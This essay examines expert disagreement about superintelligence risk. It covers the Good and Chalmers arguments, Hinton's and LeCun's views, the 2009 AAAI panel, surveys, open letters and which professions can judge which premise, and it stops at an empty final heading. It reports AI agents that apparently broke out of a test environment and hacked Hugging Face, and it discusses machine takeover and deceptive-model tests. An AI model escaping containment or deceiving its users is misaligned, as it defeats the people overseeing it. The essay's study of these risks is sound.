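# Expert opinion and expert disagreement about superintelligence

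## What is in dispute, and why consult experts about it?

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether people could, and whether humanity would survive if they did. No experiment can settle these questions beforehand, so outsiders usually ask experts for their opinions, which are hard to reconcile.

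Two AI researchers who won the same prize for the same work disagree about whether AI puts humanity in serious danger. In September 2026, BBC Newsnight presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Geoffrey Hinton if he would put the odds of AI killing everyone in the next ten years above 10%. Hinton replied that nobody knows how to estimate such a thing, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). About three weeks later, Fortune published an interview in which Yann LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) adds that both men, with Yoshua Bengio, won the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technique behind current AI. Bengio shares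 Hinton's worry.

Some of the gap comes from the way people quote the numbers. The 10% came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that he had just put extinction within ten years at over 10%. Hinton's own older figure is 10% to 20%, with no ten-year limit. Axios gives it as the chance of extinction, but in an interview that Fortune covered, he gave it as the chance of machines taking over and called it a "wild guess". LeCun also thinks any figure is a wild guess, though in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) he suggested a low but nonzero chance, calling doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

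Some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. A more precise term is "existential risk", which means the risk of human extinction or of a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's future. This definition excludes a collapse from which people recover after two centuries, but it could include permanent rule by machines even if everyone stays alive. Someone can therefore consistently put existential risk at 20% and extinction at 2%, and a newspaper that prints only one of these numbers will make that person seem more or less worried than they are.

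### The argument for superintelligence

I. J. Good, a statistician from Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

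The philosopher David Chalmers later broke the reasoning into premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one is false. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) defines a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His three premises are as follows.

1. **Equivalence.** There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
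2. **Extension.** If there is human-level AI, there will soon after be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. **Amplification.** If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon after be superintelligence.

Here, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, which is much looser than most enthusiasts would want. Every premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban, so someone who expects governments to outlaw the research can still accept all three premises.

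Chalmers argues for equivalence on the grounds that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a simulation which behaves like a brain would count as AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should manage it faster. Critics such as Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus hold that human thought is not ordinary computation. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build machines that use whatever other process the brain uses. John Searle objects that a machine might behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

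Whether human-level AI can be extended beyond the human level depends on how people reach it. A perfect copy of a brain might be a dead end, because making the copy more faithful wouldn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning looks easier to extend, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Anyone who denies the premise has to hold that humans are near a ceiling of intelligence, or that the human ability to build minds happens to stop at the human level. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, though he doesn't claim to have refuted them.

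Good's loop depends on amplification, which rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations give a hundredfold gain. But if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on by halves, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument itself, but he thinks the most likely thing to stop an explosion is a decision by people or the machines not to continue.

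### From superintelligence to danger

None of this makes superintelligence dangerous yet. Chalmers leaves open whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad, and lists an end to poverty and a cure for all known diseases among the possible results, next to an end to the human race. The bad outcome needs two more premises, which people often run together with the first three:

4. **Harmful goals.** Superintelligent systems would have goals whose pursuit harms people.
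5. **Failed prevention.** People would not manage to prevent the harm.

Chalmers thinks a superintelligence's goals would depend a good deal on how it is created. Systems derived from human brains would probably keep human values, including the bad ones. Other systems would have whatever values their makers managed to give them, and might pass those values on to the machines they build. Hinton similarly said in the BBC interview, which NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* also covered, that people must work out how to design such a system "so that it won't want to" get rid of them. He supports the fifth premise by arguing in Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) that a takeover would leave no second chance.

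A catastrophe could also happen even if the fourth premise is false. A person with harmful goals could use a very capable machine to make a weapon, even if the machine had no goals of its own and fell well short of superintelligence. Arguments that machines won't seek power don't address this risk.

Separating the premises shows more specifically where LeCun disagrees with Hinton. In 2023, according to Digital Trends, LeCun called the fear of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines", which denies the fourth premise. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked of them, that the test environments were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". Hinton cites the same incident as a sign that things people dismissed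 as science fiction a few years ago have already happened.

LeCun also doubts that the process will be fast. At a press event in Seoul in October, he said that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He doesn't seem to reject equivalence. He argues in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that present methods will not reach human-level AI "for quite a while", and his own company, AMI Labs, is trying to build systems that overcome the limits he sees in today's models.

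Timing alone can produce a large disagreement. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers, who takes Good's argument seriously, wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but that it was more likely than not before 2100. Someone who accepts all five premises and expects superintelligence in 2080 should give a very low answer to Derbyshire's question, because it covers only ten years.

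Modest differences on each premise also multiply. Take someone who gives each of the five a 63% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. That person ends up at about 10% for the whole chain. Someone who gives each of them 40% ends up at about 1%. The two could talk for an hour about any single premise and find each other quite reasonable. (Hinton did not get his number this way. He says that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".)

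People who are equally alarmed also disagree about what to do. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) describes several of their positions. Bengio wants limits on the deployment of models that can evade human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants a complete stop to the training of superhuman systems. Hubinger stays at Anthropic, which he says is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Hinton compares the situation to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, though he has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. A headline saying that experts disagree could refer to any of these disagreements.

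### Why an outsider would defer

An expert is someone whose training and experience make their judgement on some question more reliable than a layperson's. Engagement with a question means having studied the main arguments about it closely enough to state and answer them. A person can have one without the other. An engineer may know a great deal about training neural networks and never have thought about the amplification premise, which a philosopher who has never trained a network may have studied for years.

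Deference means adopting a belief because someone better placed to judge it holds it, without judging the argument oneself, as people do when they take a pharmacist's word about a dose. An outsider can follow Chalmers's logic but can't tell whether the returns to machine-designed AI will diminish, or whether the goals that developers train into a system will hold as the system grows more capable. If specialists get such questions right more often than the outsider would, the outsider does better by deferring to them.

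That reason only covers questions on which the specialist really does have an advantage. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) quotes Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, making this point against Hinton: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific". He has a point about the 10% estimate, and Hinton half concedes it when he says that nobody knows how to give a sensible one. But that is no reason to dismiss what Hinton knows about neural networks. It makes more sense to defer one premise at a time, and the right person to ask may differ from one premise to the next. LeCun applies the same rule to jobs, telling people to listen to economists and ignore the heads of AI companies.

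Deference also assumes that specialists have examined the question and that somebody has listened to them. Two complaints cast doubt on these assumptions. One is that specialists neglected the question, as Chalmers said of academics in 2010. The other is that the people who worried about superintelligence built their case without consulting or answering those who knew the technology. Both could be true. If specialists never examined the argument, little follows from their silence, and nobody should count it as dissent. If the worriers never consulted specialists, their case may contain mistakes that a specialist would have caught quickly.

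### Likelihood ratios

An outsider also needs a way to measure how much an expert's opinion should count. The standard measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a neighbour's light is on and we want to know whether she is home. Her light is on 90% of the evenings she is home and 30% of the evenings she is out, because she sometimes forgets to turn it off. The ratio is 90 to 30, or 3. Anyone who started with even odds that she was home should now put the odds at three to one, a probability of 75%. If a timer turned the light on every evening, the ratio would be 1 and the light would be no evidence of whether she was home.

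The rule is to multiply the starting odds by the ratio, so odds of zero always stay at zero. Good worked in this tradition, and Gizmodo recounts that he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that evidence could in principle change his mind.

An expert's statement is evidence in the same way as the neighbour's light. If a person would issue the same warning or reassurance whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the statement should hardly change anyone's beliefs. LeCun in effect says this about the heads of AI companies, who in his view have a vested interest in making their products sound powerful. Hinton suggests something similar about Huang, whose company profits when AI development is fast.

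## How far were specialists absent from the debate, and why?

Academics mostly ignored superintelligence for 45 years after Good's article. A panel of leading AI researchers examined the idea in 2009 and doubted it. Opinion in the field began to shift around 2014, and AI researchers now frequently argue about it in public.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) trace the idea of machines taking over to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that they might one day hold supremacy over the world. By 1951 Turing was telling the public to expect machines to take control, but for many years afterwards, they add, academics wrote little about the idea.

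### From Good's article to Chalmers's

Although Good was an eminent academic, Chalmers writes, his article went "largely unappreciated at the time". The discussion that followed took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, an independent organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chalmers took up the subject in earnest only after the organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York invited him to speak.

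He names the exceptions in a footnote. They are the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and the earliest of the works he cites dates from 1988. Hofstadter also organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Four names in 45 years is thin, though Chalmers offered them as examples and didn't claim to have searched thoroughly. (Elsewhere in the same paper he cites a fifth, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who wrote in 1985 about how fast such a process could run.)

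Specialists had plenty to say once someone asked them. After Chalmers's paper appeared, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* solicited commentaries on it from philosophers, AI researchers, biologists and others. The guest editor, Awret (2012), reports in *Introduction* that more than 20 came in, enough for two special issues. Several AI researchers disputed particular premises. Drew McDermott argued that breakthroughs in hardware are discontinuous and unpredictable, so nobody can assume that a method which reaches human-level AI will go further. Igor Aleksander argued that designing a machine that can design machines as well as its makers can is much harder than Chalmers supposed. An outsider would want objections of this kind from specialists, but these appeared 47 years after Good's article.

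### The 2009 panel

Before Chalmers published, one group of specialists had looked at the question. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. They talked by email and phone for several months and met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

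*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The subgroup on long-term concerns advised AI scientists to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explain why scientists felt comfortable. Some panellists wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion properly and work out how likely one was.

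Specialists did consider the argument in 2009, but the panel's interim report contains almost no reasoning against it. The nearest thing is a remark that the field had made "relatively graceful" progress and that AI scientists found the pace somewhat disappointing. Nobody who had made the case in print for an intelligence explosion, such as Bostrom or Hanson, sat on the panel.

At least one member of the panel strongly dissented from its overall view. David McAllester, a computer scientist in Chicago, has said that machines will inevitably design smarter versions of themselves, and has called the result an "incredibly dangerous scenario". According to *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on the blog Slate Star Codex, McAllester chaired the panel's group on long-term control.

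Bart Selman, Horvitz's co-chair, looked back on the panel in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides from about five years later. He recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. Since then, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their view, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. He added that the field had not predicted this success and that many researchers had moved away from the neural networks behind it.

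This suggests that the panel's 2009 verdict depended heavily on the slow pace of progress at the time. The panel had doubted both that superintelligence would come soon and that people would lose control of it if it came. Slow progress was a fair reason for the first doubt but a much weaker reason for the second.

### Lists and counter-lists

By 2015 Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had all voiced concern about AI, and journalists replied that none of them was an AI researcher. *Popular Science* ran a piece titled "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better". Alexander noticed that such articles kept quoting the same few sceptics, chiefly LeCun and Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu. He responded with a list of ten living researchers, plus Turing and Good. He included only full professors with highly cited work and respected scientists at large companies,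 and only if they had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity or extreme risk.

The "or" allowed Alexander to include some people who weren't exactly worried. Moravec looks forward to machines that surpass people. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (a method that trains systems by reward), said that future AIs "will not be under our control" and that ordinary humans would inevitably become less important, but he wanted society to set up mechanisms to make this go well. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, is the most clearly alarmed person on the list. Ten names are enough to refute the claim that no real expert took the danger seriously, but not to show what most experts thought, and Alexander had picked these ten because they disagreed with the newspapers.

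Alexander thought that the two camps were closer than the press suggested. Both held that human-level AI was a long way off, that a few bright people should start work on the problem, and that nobody should ban AI research. LeCun had said that even a very unlikely and distant risk deserved thought and precautionary measures.

The argument resumed in 2016, when Oren Etzioni published an article in *MIT Technology Review* headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel and by then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had asked AAAI fellows when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 replied, a response rate of 41%. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years", and 25% chose "never".

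In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would come, not whether AI was a threat. He had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the respondents weren't worried. Russell had taken part in the survey and chosen "in more than 25 years". A very worried professor and an entirely relaxed one could both give that answer, so it is almost no evidence of whether experts consider AI a threat. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They also cited a survey by Bostrom that had asked about harm directly, in which more than half of the respondents gave a bad or catastrophic outcome a chance of at least 15%.

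Etzioni replied that scientists should assess such risks with data and that his article had supplied some. He did not defend inferring "no threat" from "more than 25 years". Dafoe and Russell were right on the narrow question of what his survey showed.

### The public letters

In 2023, serious AI researchers publicly expressed concern about extinction. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the first signers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, both writers of the standard AI textbook and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but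 Meta's leaders did not sign.

The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism and proposes no policy, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it alongside someone who puts it at 50%. It established that many specialists took the risk seriously, but not how serious they thought it was.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, went much further. Its statement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. Hinton and Bengio both signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put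 the total at over 50,000 signatures, which reflects public feeling more than expertise.

But the text gives experts an unusual role, because the ban would last until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. If they disagreed or said nothing, it would stay in place. Ten years earlier, Alexander wrote that no leader of the worried camp wanted to ban AI research. By 2025, the two most famous scientists in that camp wanted to ban one kind of it.

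On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading developers published the third document, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could slow automated AI development if that became necessary. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers that day in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 1,134. The list had grown to 1,224 by the time the blogger Zvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so Meta was no longer absent.

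*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the letter's signers and said "they don't want a pause". The signers' comments on the letter's website show a good deal of doubt. According to *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (The Decoder, 2026), Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely hard and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take.

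The list isn't a poll of AI researchers either. Of the 1,134 names, 533 come from Anthropic and 191 from Google, a much larger company. The signers also include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

Judging by what they have signed, several heads of AI companies will say that the risk is real as long as the statement doesn't restrict their own companies. When an open letter in March 2023 asked for a pause in AI development, Musk was the only company leader to sign. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though not Meta's leaders, endorsed the extinction statement, which didn't ask them to do anything specific. As of October 2025 none had signed the call for a prohibition. Amodei then signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks no company to slow down now. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares the earlier texts.

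The record since then is more mixed. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face breach, which is a sacrifice for a company. On 28 September leading academics and senior company scientists, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published a joint paper on the prospect of an intelligence explosion, 61 years after Good's article on the idea, which few of his colleagues appreciated.

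### Why specialists kept quiet

Chalmers guessed that the "highly speculative flavor" of the subject put academics off. This explanation has the best evidence. The AAAI panel discussed the intelligence explosion together with science fiction, Asimov's laws of robotics and popular films about robots, and complained that the public dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked practical ones. Opinion then shifted when systems became able to interpret images and sound, which made the subject less speculative. Better machine vision shouldn't have changed researchers' minds if they had kept quiet purely out of prejudice.

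Many specialists may have stayed out of the debate because they thought it was too early. Selman recalls that the panel saw a need for careful study but no great urgency. Silence is reasonable for someone who expects human-level AI in a century and has more immediate work to do.

The idea of superintelligence did attract ridicule. When Chalmers spoke about the singularity, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci wrote on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), that after one dubious argument "things just got bizarre". Alexander recalls that around 2007 most people laughed at the idea and told him to come back when someone other than internet crackpots believed it. Etzioni's 2016 article quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and Etzioni later apologised for printing it.

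It is harder to show that mockery kept anyone quiet. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, introduced his interest in the singularity by saying that he risked "going out on a limb" in proper scientific circles. Russell reported that senior people who had never shown public concern were "privately thinking" that the field must take the issue very seriously. His account is second-hand, and he was trying to win his colleagues over, but the Center for AI Safety evidently believed something similar. Its *Statement on AI Risk* explains that it is short partly because "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks.

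Ridicule can deter sceptics too. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism, lists "AI Risk Denialism" among its keywords and proposes interventions to reduce scepticism among AI researchers. A sceptic who reads this might well conclude that the other side sees his doubts as a disorder and does not plan to answer them.

People also often suggest that working on the subject didn't help an academic career. Direct evidence is scarce, but this is plausible, because the main venues were forums and independent workshops, and universities don't promote people for forum posts. Alexander's list doesn't show whether it's true, since he included only people who had already made their names. Russell's career was secure when he wrote a book on the danger in 2019, because he had long since written the field's textbook. Slate Star Codex's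 *Book Review* (2020) treated that book as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about, which implies that most of them hadn't thought so not long before.

LeCun's worry about hype suggests a more concrete professional motive. He wrote in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. When AI failed to live up to inflated expectations, sponsors cut research budgets. A researcher who remembered those cuts had reason to play down talk of superintelligence, whether it came from enthusiasts or from people who feared it.

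Employers can also keep people quiet. Of the 1,134 people on the copied "Pacing the Frontier" list, 267 withheld their names. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to avoid email from strangers. But the pressure depends a lot on where someone works. At Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders had signed, an employee took little risk by signing, and a few may have felt awkward about not signing.

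### Who gains from which opinion

Critics suspected that the 2023 statement was an advertisement. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. LeCun suspects that company heads talk about such risks because it makes their products sound powerful. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* extended the suspicion to both sides, asking how the public can trust people whose livelihoods depend either on investing in AI or on protecting everyone from it.

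The more recent warnings have worked badly as marketing. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, investors sold shares and prices fell, according to Business Today. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at the time. But the companies have a subtler interest in a rule that would slow everyone at once. Nolan reports that they fear losing ground to less cautious rivals if they slow down alone. Such a rule would remove that fear, and it would also tend to preserve the lead of whoever was in front when it took effect. So the head of a leading company could sincerely want the rule and still profit from it.

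Safety organisations have an interest in the same direction. The Center for AI Safety exists to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and it would have trouble paying its staff if donors stopped believing in those risks. These groups have also done much to organise the visible expert opinion. The Future of Life Institute ran the 2025 statement, the Center for AI Safety ran the 2023 one, and two other nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise "Pacing the Frontier". Alexander's 2015 list ends by thanking people at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute for their help. This doesn't make the signatures less genuine, but it does mean that worried specialists have had people whose job is to find them and collect their names, while unworried ones mostly haven't.

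The best-known sceptics also usually had employers with something at stake. LeCun ran Facebook's AI lab, Ng worked at Baidu and Horvitz at Microsoft. Etzioni was chief executive of a nonprofit institute, but Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* reports that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen formed it partly to counter messages that AI could threaten humanity. An institute with that purpose was unlikely to choose a pessimist to run it.

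### What lab staff think in private

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years working on the initial training of models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". According to Business Today, he also claimed that people who build AI voice such fears in private. Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed publicly: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans."

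The BBC then spoke to several people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and found the opposite mood. According to the Albanian news site Mesazhi, which retold the interviews, some of them answered the warnings with "Lol". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new alarm was exaggerated because it came without detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind, attributed the mockery partly to the idea being old. He said people in the industry had discussed it for years and had not suddenly started thinking last week that AI would kill everyone.

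Both accounts can be true. The companies employ thousands of people, and neither Coxon nor the BBC tried to count how many hold each view. If opinion were evenly split, Coxon would still have had frightened colleagues and the BBC would still have found people who laughed. Friends at work and colleagues at the same firm also tend to think alike. Anthropic staff signed the July letter in much greater numbers than Meta's, so Coxon and Fraser could easily each be right about the people they knew.

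Jain has since founded a company that researches AI safety. He could expect to gain from public alarm, so his impatience with the most extreme warnings is somewhat more persuasive. He does worry about users and hackers who get around the safety limits on models.

### Who is still missing

The BBC's interviewees complained that Coxon had said AI agents might make and use biological weapons but had not explained how. A machine-learning engineer can't do much to fill that gap. Virologists and epidemiologists could say whether an engineered disease might kill everyone, but they have contributed far more signatures than analysis. Pandemic scientists, climate scientists, economists, legal scholars and nuclear scientists signed the 2023 statement, but signing one sentence takes little effort and doesn't show an outsider which step of the argument the signer has examined. "Pacing the Frontier" came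 from company employees, so it didn't widen the range of disciplines.

Sceptics who answer the arguments in detail are also scarce, at least compared with those who give quotes to newspapers. Alexander complained about an expert who had dismissed the danger by saying that smart computers won't create their own goals, when Bostrom's worry is about goals that people give the machine and specify badly. Dafoe and Russell made the same complaint about Etzioni, who had attacked Bostrom's survey without addressing the main argument of Bostrom's book.

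There are exceptions, such as McDermott and Aleksander, who answered Chalmers premise by premise. A more recent essay in Noema argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely because the scenario depends on dubious assumptions about how life, intelligence and technology evolve. According to the essay, a superintelligent system would run into physical limits before it could go rogue, and researchers would have several points at which to step in. These claims are specific enough that a critic can say which limit doesn't hold or which intervention would fail.

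Some criticism of the worried side comes from within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good and has financed much of the work on AI risk. These critics say the movement neglects outside experts, and they point to Open Philanthropy, its largest funder. Open Philanthropy hired David Humbird, a chemical engineer with long experience in industry, to report on whether cultured meat could become cheap. Ajeya Cotra, a staff analyst with a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering and computer science, wrote its 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, and Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote its report on power-seeking AI. The critics ask why Open Philanthropy chose an engineer to study meat and a philosopher to study AI.

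Defenders reply that it isn't obvious who would have done better. Cotra's question was largely about forecasting, which engineers don't learn by building neural networks. Hinton at one time typically declined to predict anything about existential risk more than five years ahead. Carlsmith had to state an argument clearly enough for others to criticize it, which philosophers are trained to do. Two prominent AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Amodei, also advised Cotra.

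Defenders add that Open Philanthropy often paid outside specialists to review its reports, though they suspect it chose people who were already interested enough in the movement's ideas to engage with them carefully. They accept that this could bias the reviews, but see no point in hiring a reviewer who will misrepresent the report. That is a fair point, but people who take an interest in AI risk are more likely than others to believe in it, so reviewers chosen this way will tend to be sympathetic. An engineer who finds the whole subject silly might spot a mistake that they all miss. It would help if funders published the reviews together with the authors' replies, as the critics request, because readers could then see whether anyone had raised the hard objections and how the authors answered them.

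## Who is an expert on superintelligence?

It is less clear which profession to ask about superintelligence than about cultured meat. Open Philanthropy knew to ask chemical engineers about cultured meat because they already design tanks for growing living cells. In *AI Timelines*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Karnofsky asks why experts have no robust consensus on when AI will transform the world. One reason is that no field studies the question the way climatologists study the climate. Several professions each know something about part of it.

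### What each profession knows

Machine learning researchers build AI systems. They learn statistics and programming, and they spend their days choosing training data, adjusting a model's design and checking whether it scores better than the last one. This teaches them which methods work, how much extra data and computing power improve a model, and how often promising ideas fail. They have the best claim to an opinion on equivalence (AI will reach the human level) and extension (AI will then surpass it). They also know something about amplification, because a self-improving machine would have to do their job, and they know whether ideas, computing power or debugging slows that work down. But their job is to improve the next model, and they rarely have to predict where the whole field will be in 20 years or how governments would react.

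AI safety researchers often have the same training as other AI researchers but run different experiments. They set up situations in which a model could gain by deceiving its user, build models with known faults to see whether inspectors can find the faults, and look for ways to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisors. No group has worked harder on whether AI would have harmful goals, and their tests are also relevant to whether efforts to prevent harm would fail. But they can only test present models, so like everyone else they have to extrapolate to superintelligence. Many of them also chose the job because they already thought the danger was serious.

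Forecasters predict events on many subjects and learn from their scores, and superforecasters are those with a measured record of unusual accuracy. They learn to ask how often similar things have happened before and to distrust vivid stories, which helps with questions about timing and about whether institutions act on warnings. Superforecasters tend to put the risk from AI well below what AI specialists say, but their record and practice come mostly from questions answered within a year or two. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* quotes Ben Landau-Taylor of the research firm Bismarck Analysis as saying that predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at the human level) fall far short of the criteria for useful combined forecasts. He credits this point to three forecasting researchers, including Philip Tetlock, who made superforecasters famous.

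Economists know most about amplification. If machines take over research, the speed of progress depends on how much extra work each improvement takes and on which tasks the machines can't speed up. Economists have measured both in other industries, although people did the research there. They also study why competing firms take risks that none of them would take without competitors, which is relevant to prevention.

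Security specialists, from nuclear strategists to computer security engineers, plan for opponents who adapt. They ask what a hostile party could get hold of, how to contain that party, and how damage would spread. This expertise is very relevant to cases where prevention fails, but it gives them almost no insight into whether machine learning will reach human level.

Philosophers learn to find the hidden premises in an argument, as Chalmers did with Good's. They can judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but usually not whether the premises are true. They can also explain what it would mean for a machine to have a goal.

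Here is roughly what each profession can contribute to each premise.

| Premise | Machine learning | AI safety | Forecasting | Economics | Security | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Which methods work and where they fail | What models can do in tests | How often predicted technologies arrive on time | Trends in cost and investment | Little | Whether thought is computation |
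| Extension | Whether training can go beyond human examples | Signs of superhuman skill in tests | Little | Little | Little | What "more intelligent" means |
| Amplification | What slows AI research down | How much research models can do alone | How long fast growth usually lasts | Returns to research, bottlenecks | Little | Whether the inference is valid |
| Harmful goals | How training shapes behaviour | Whether trained goals hold | Little | How agents respond to incentives | How opponents hide their intentions | What counts as having a goal |
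| Failed prevention | How fast developers can fix faults | Whether people can supervise the system | How often institutions act on warnings | Why rivals cut corners | Containment, sabotage, arms races | Little |

Nobody's training covers all five rows well, and expertise on some premises can do little to narrow the overall estimate when the others are guesses. Suppose a machine learning researcher rightly gives equivalence and extension 90% each but can only guess at the other three. If she guesses 20% for each, the risk comes to about 0.6%. If she guesses 80%, it comes to about 41%.

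### Regular environments and prompt feedback

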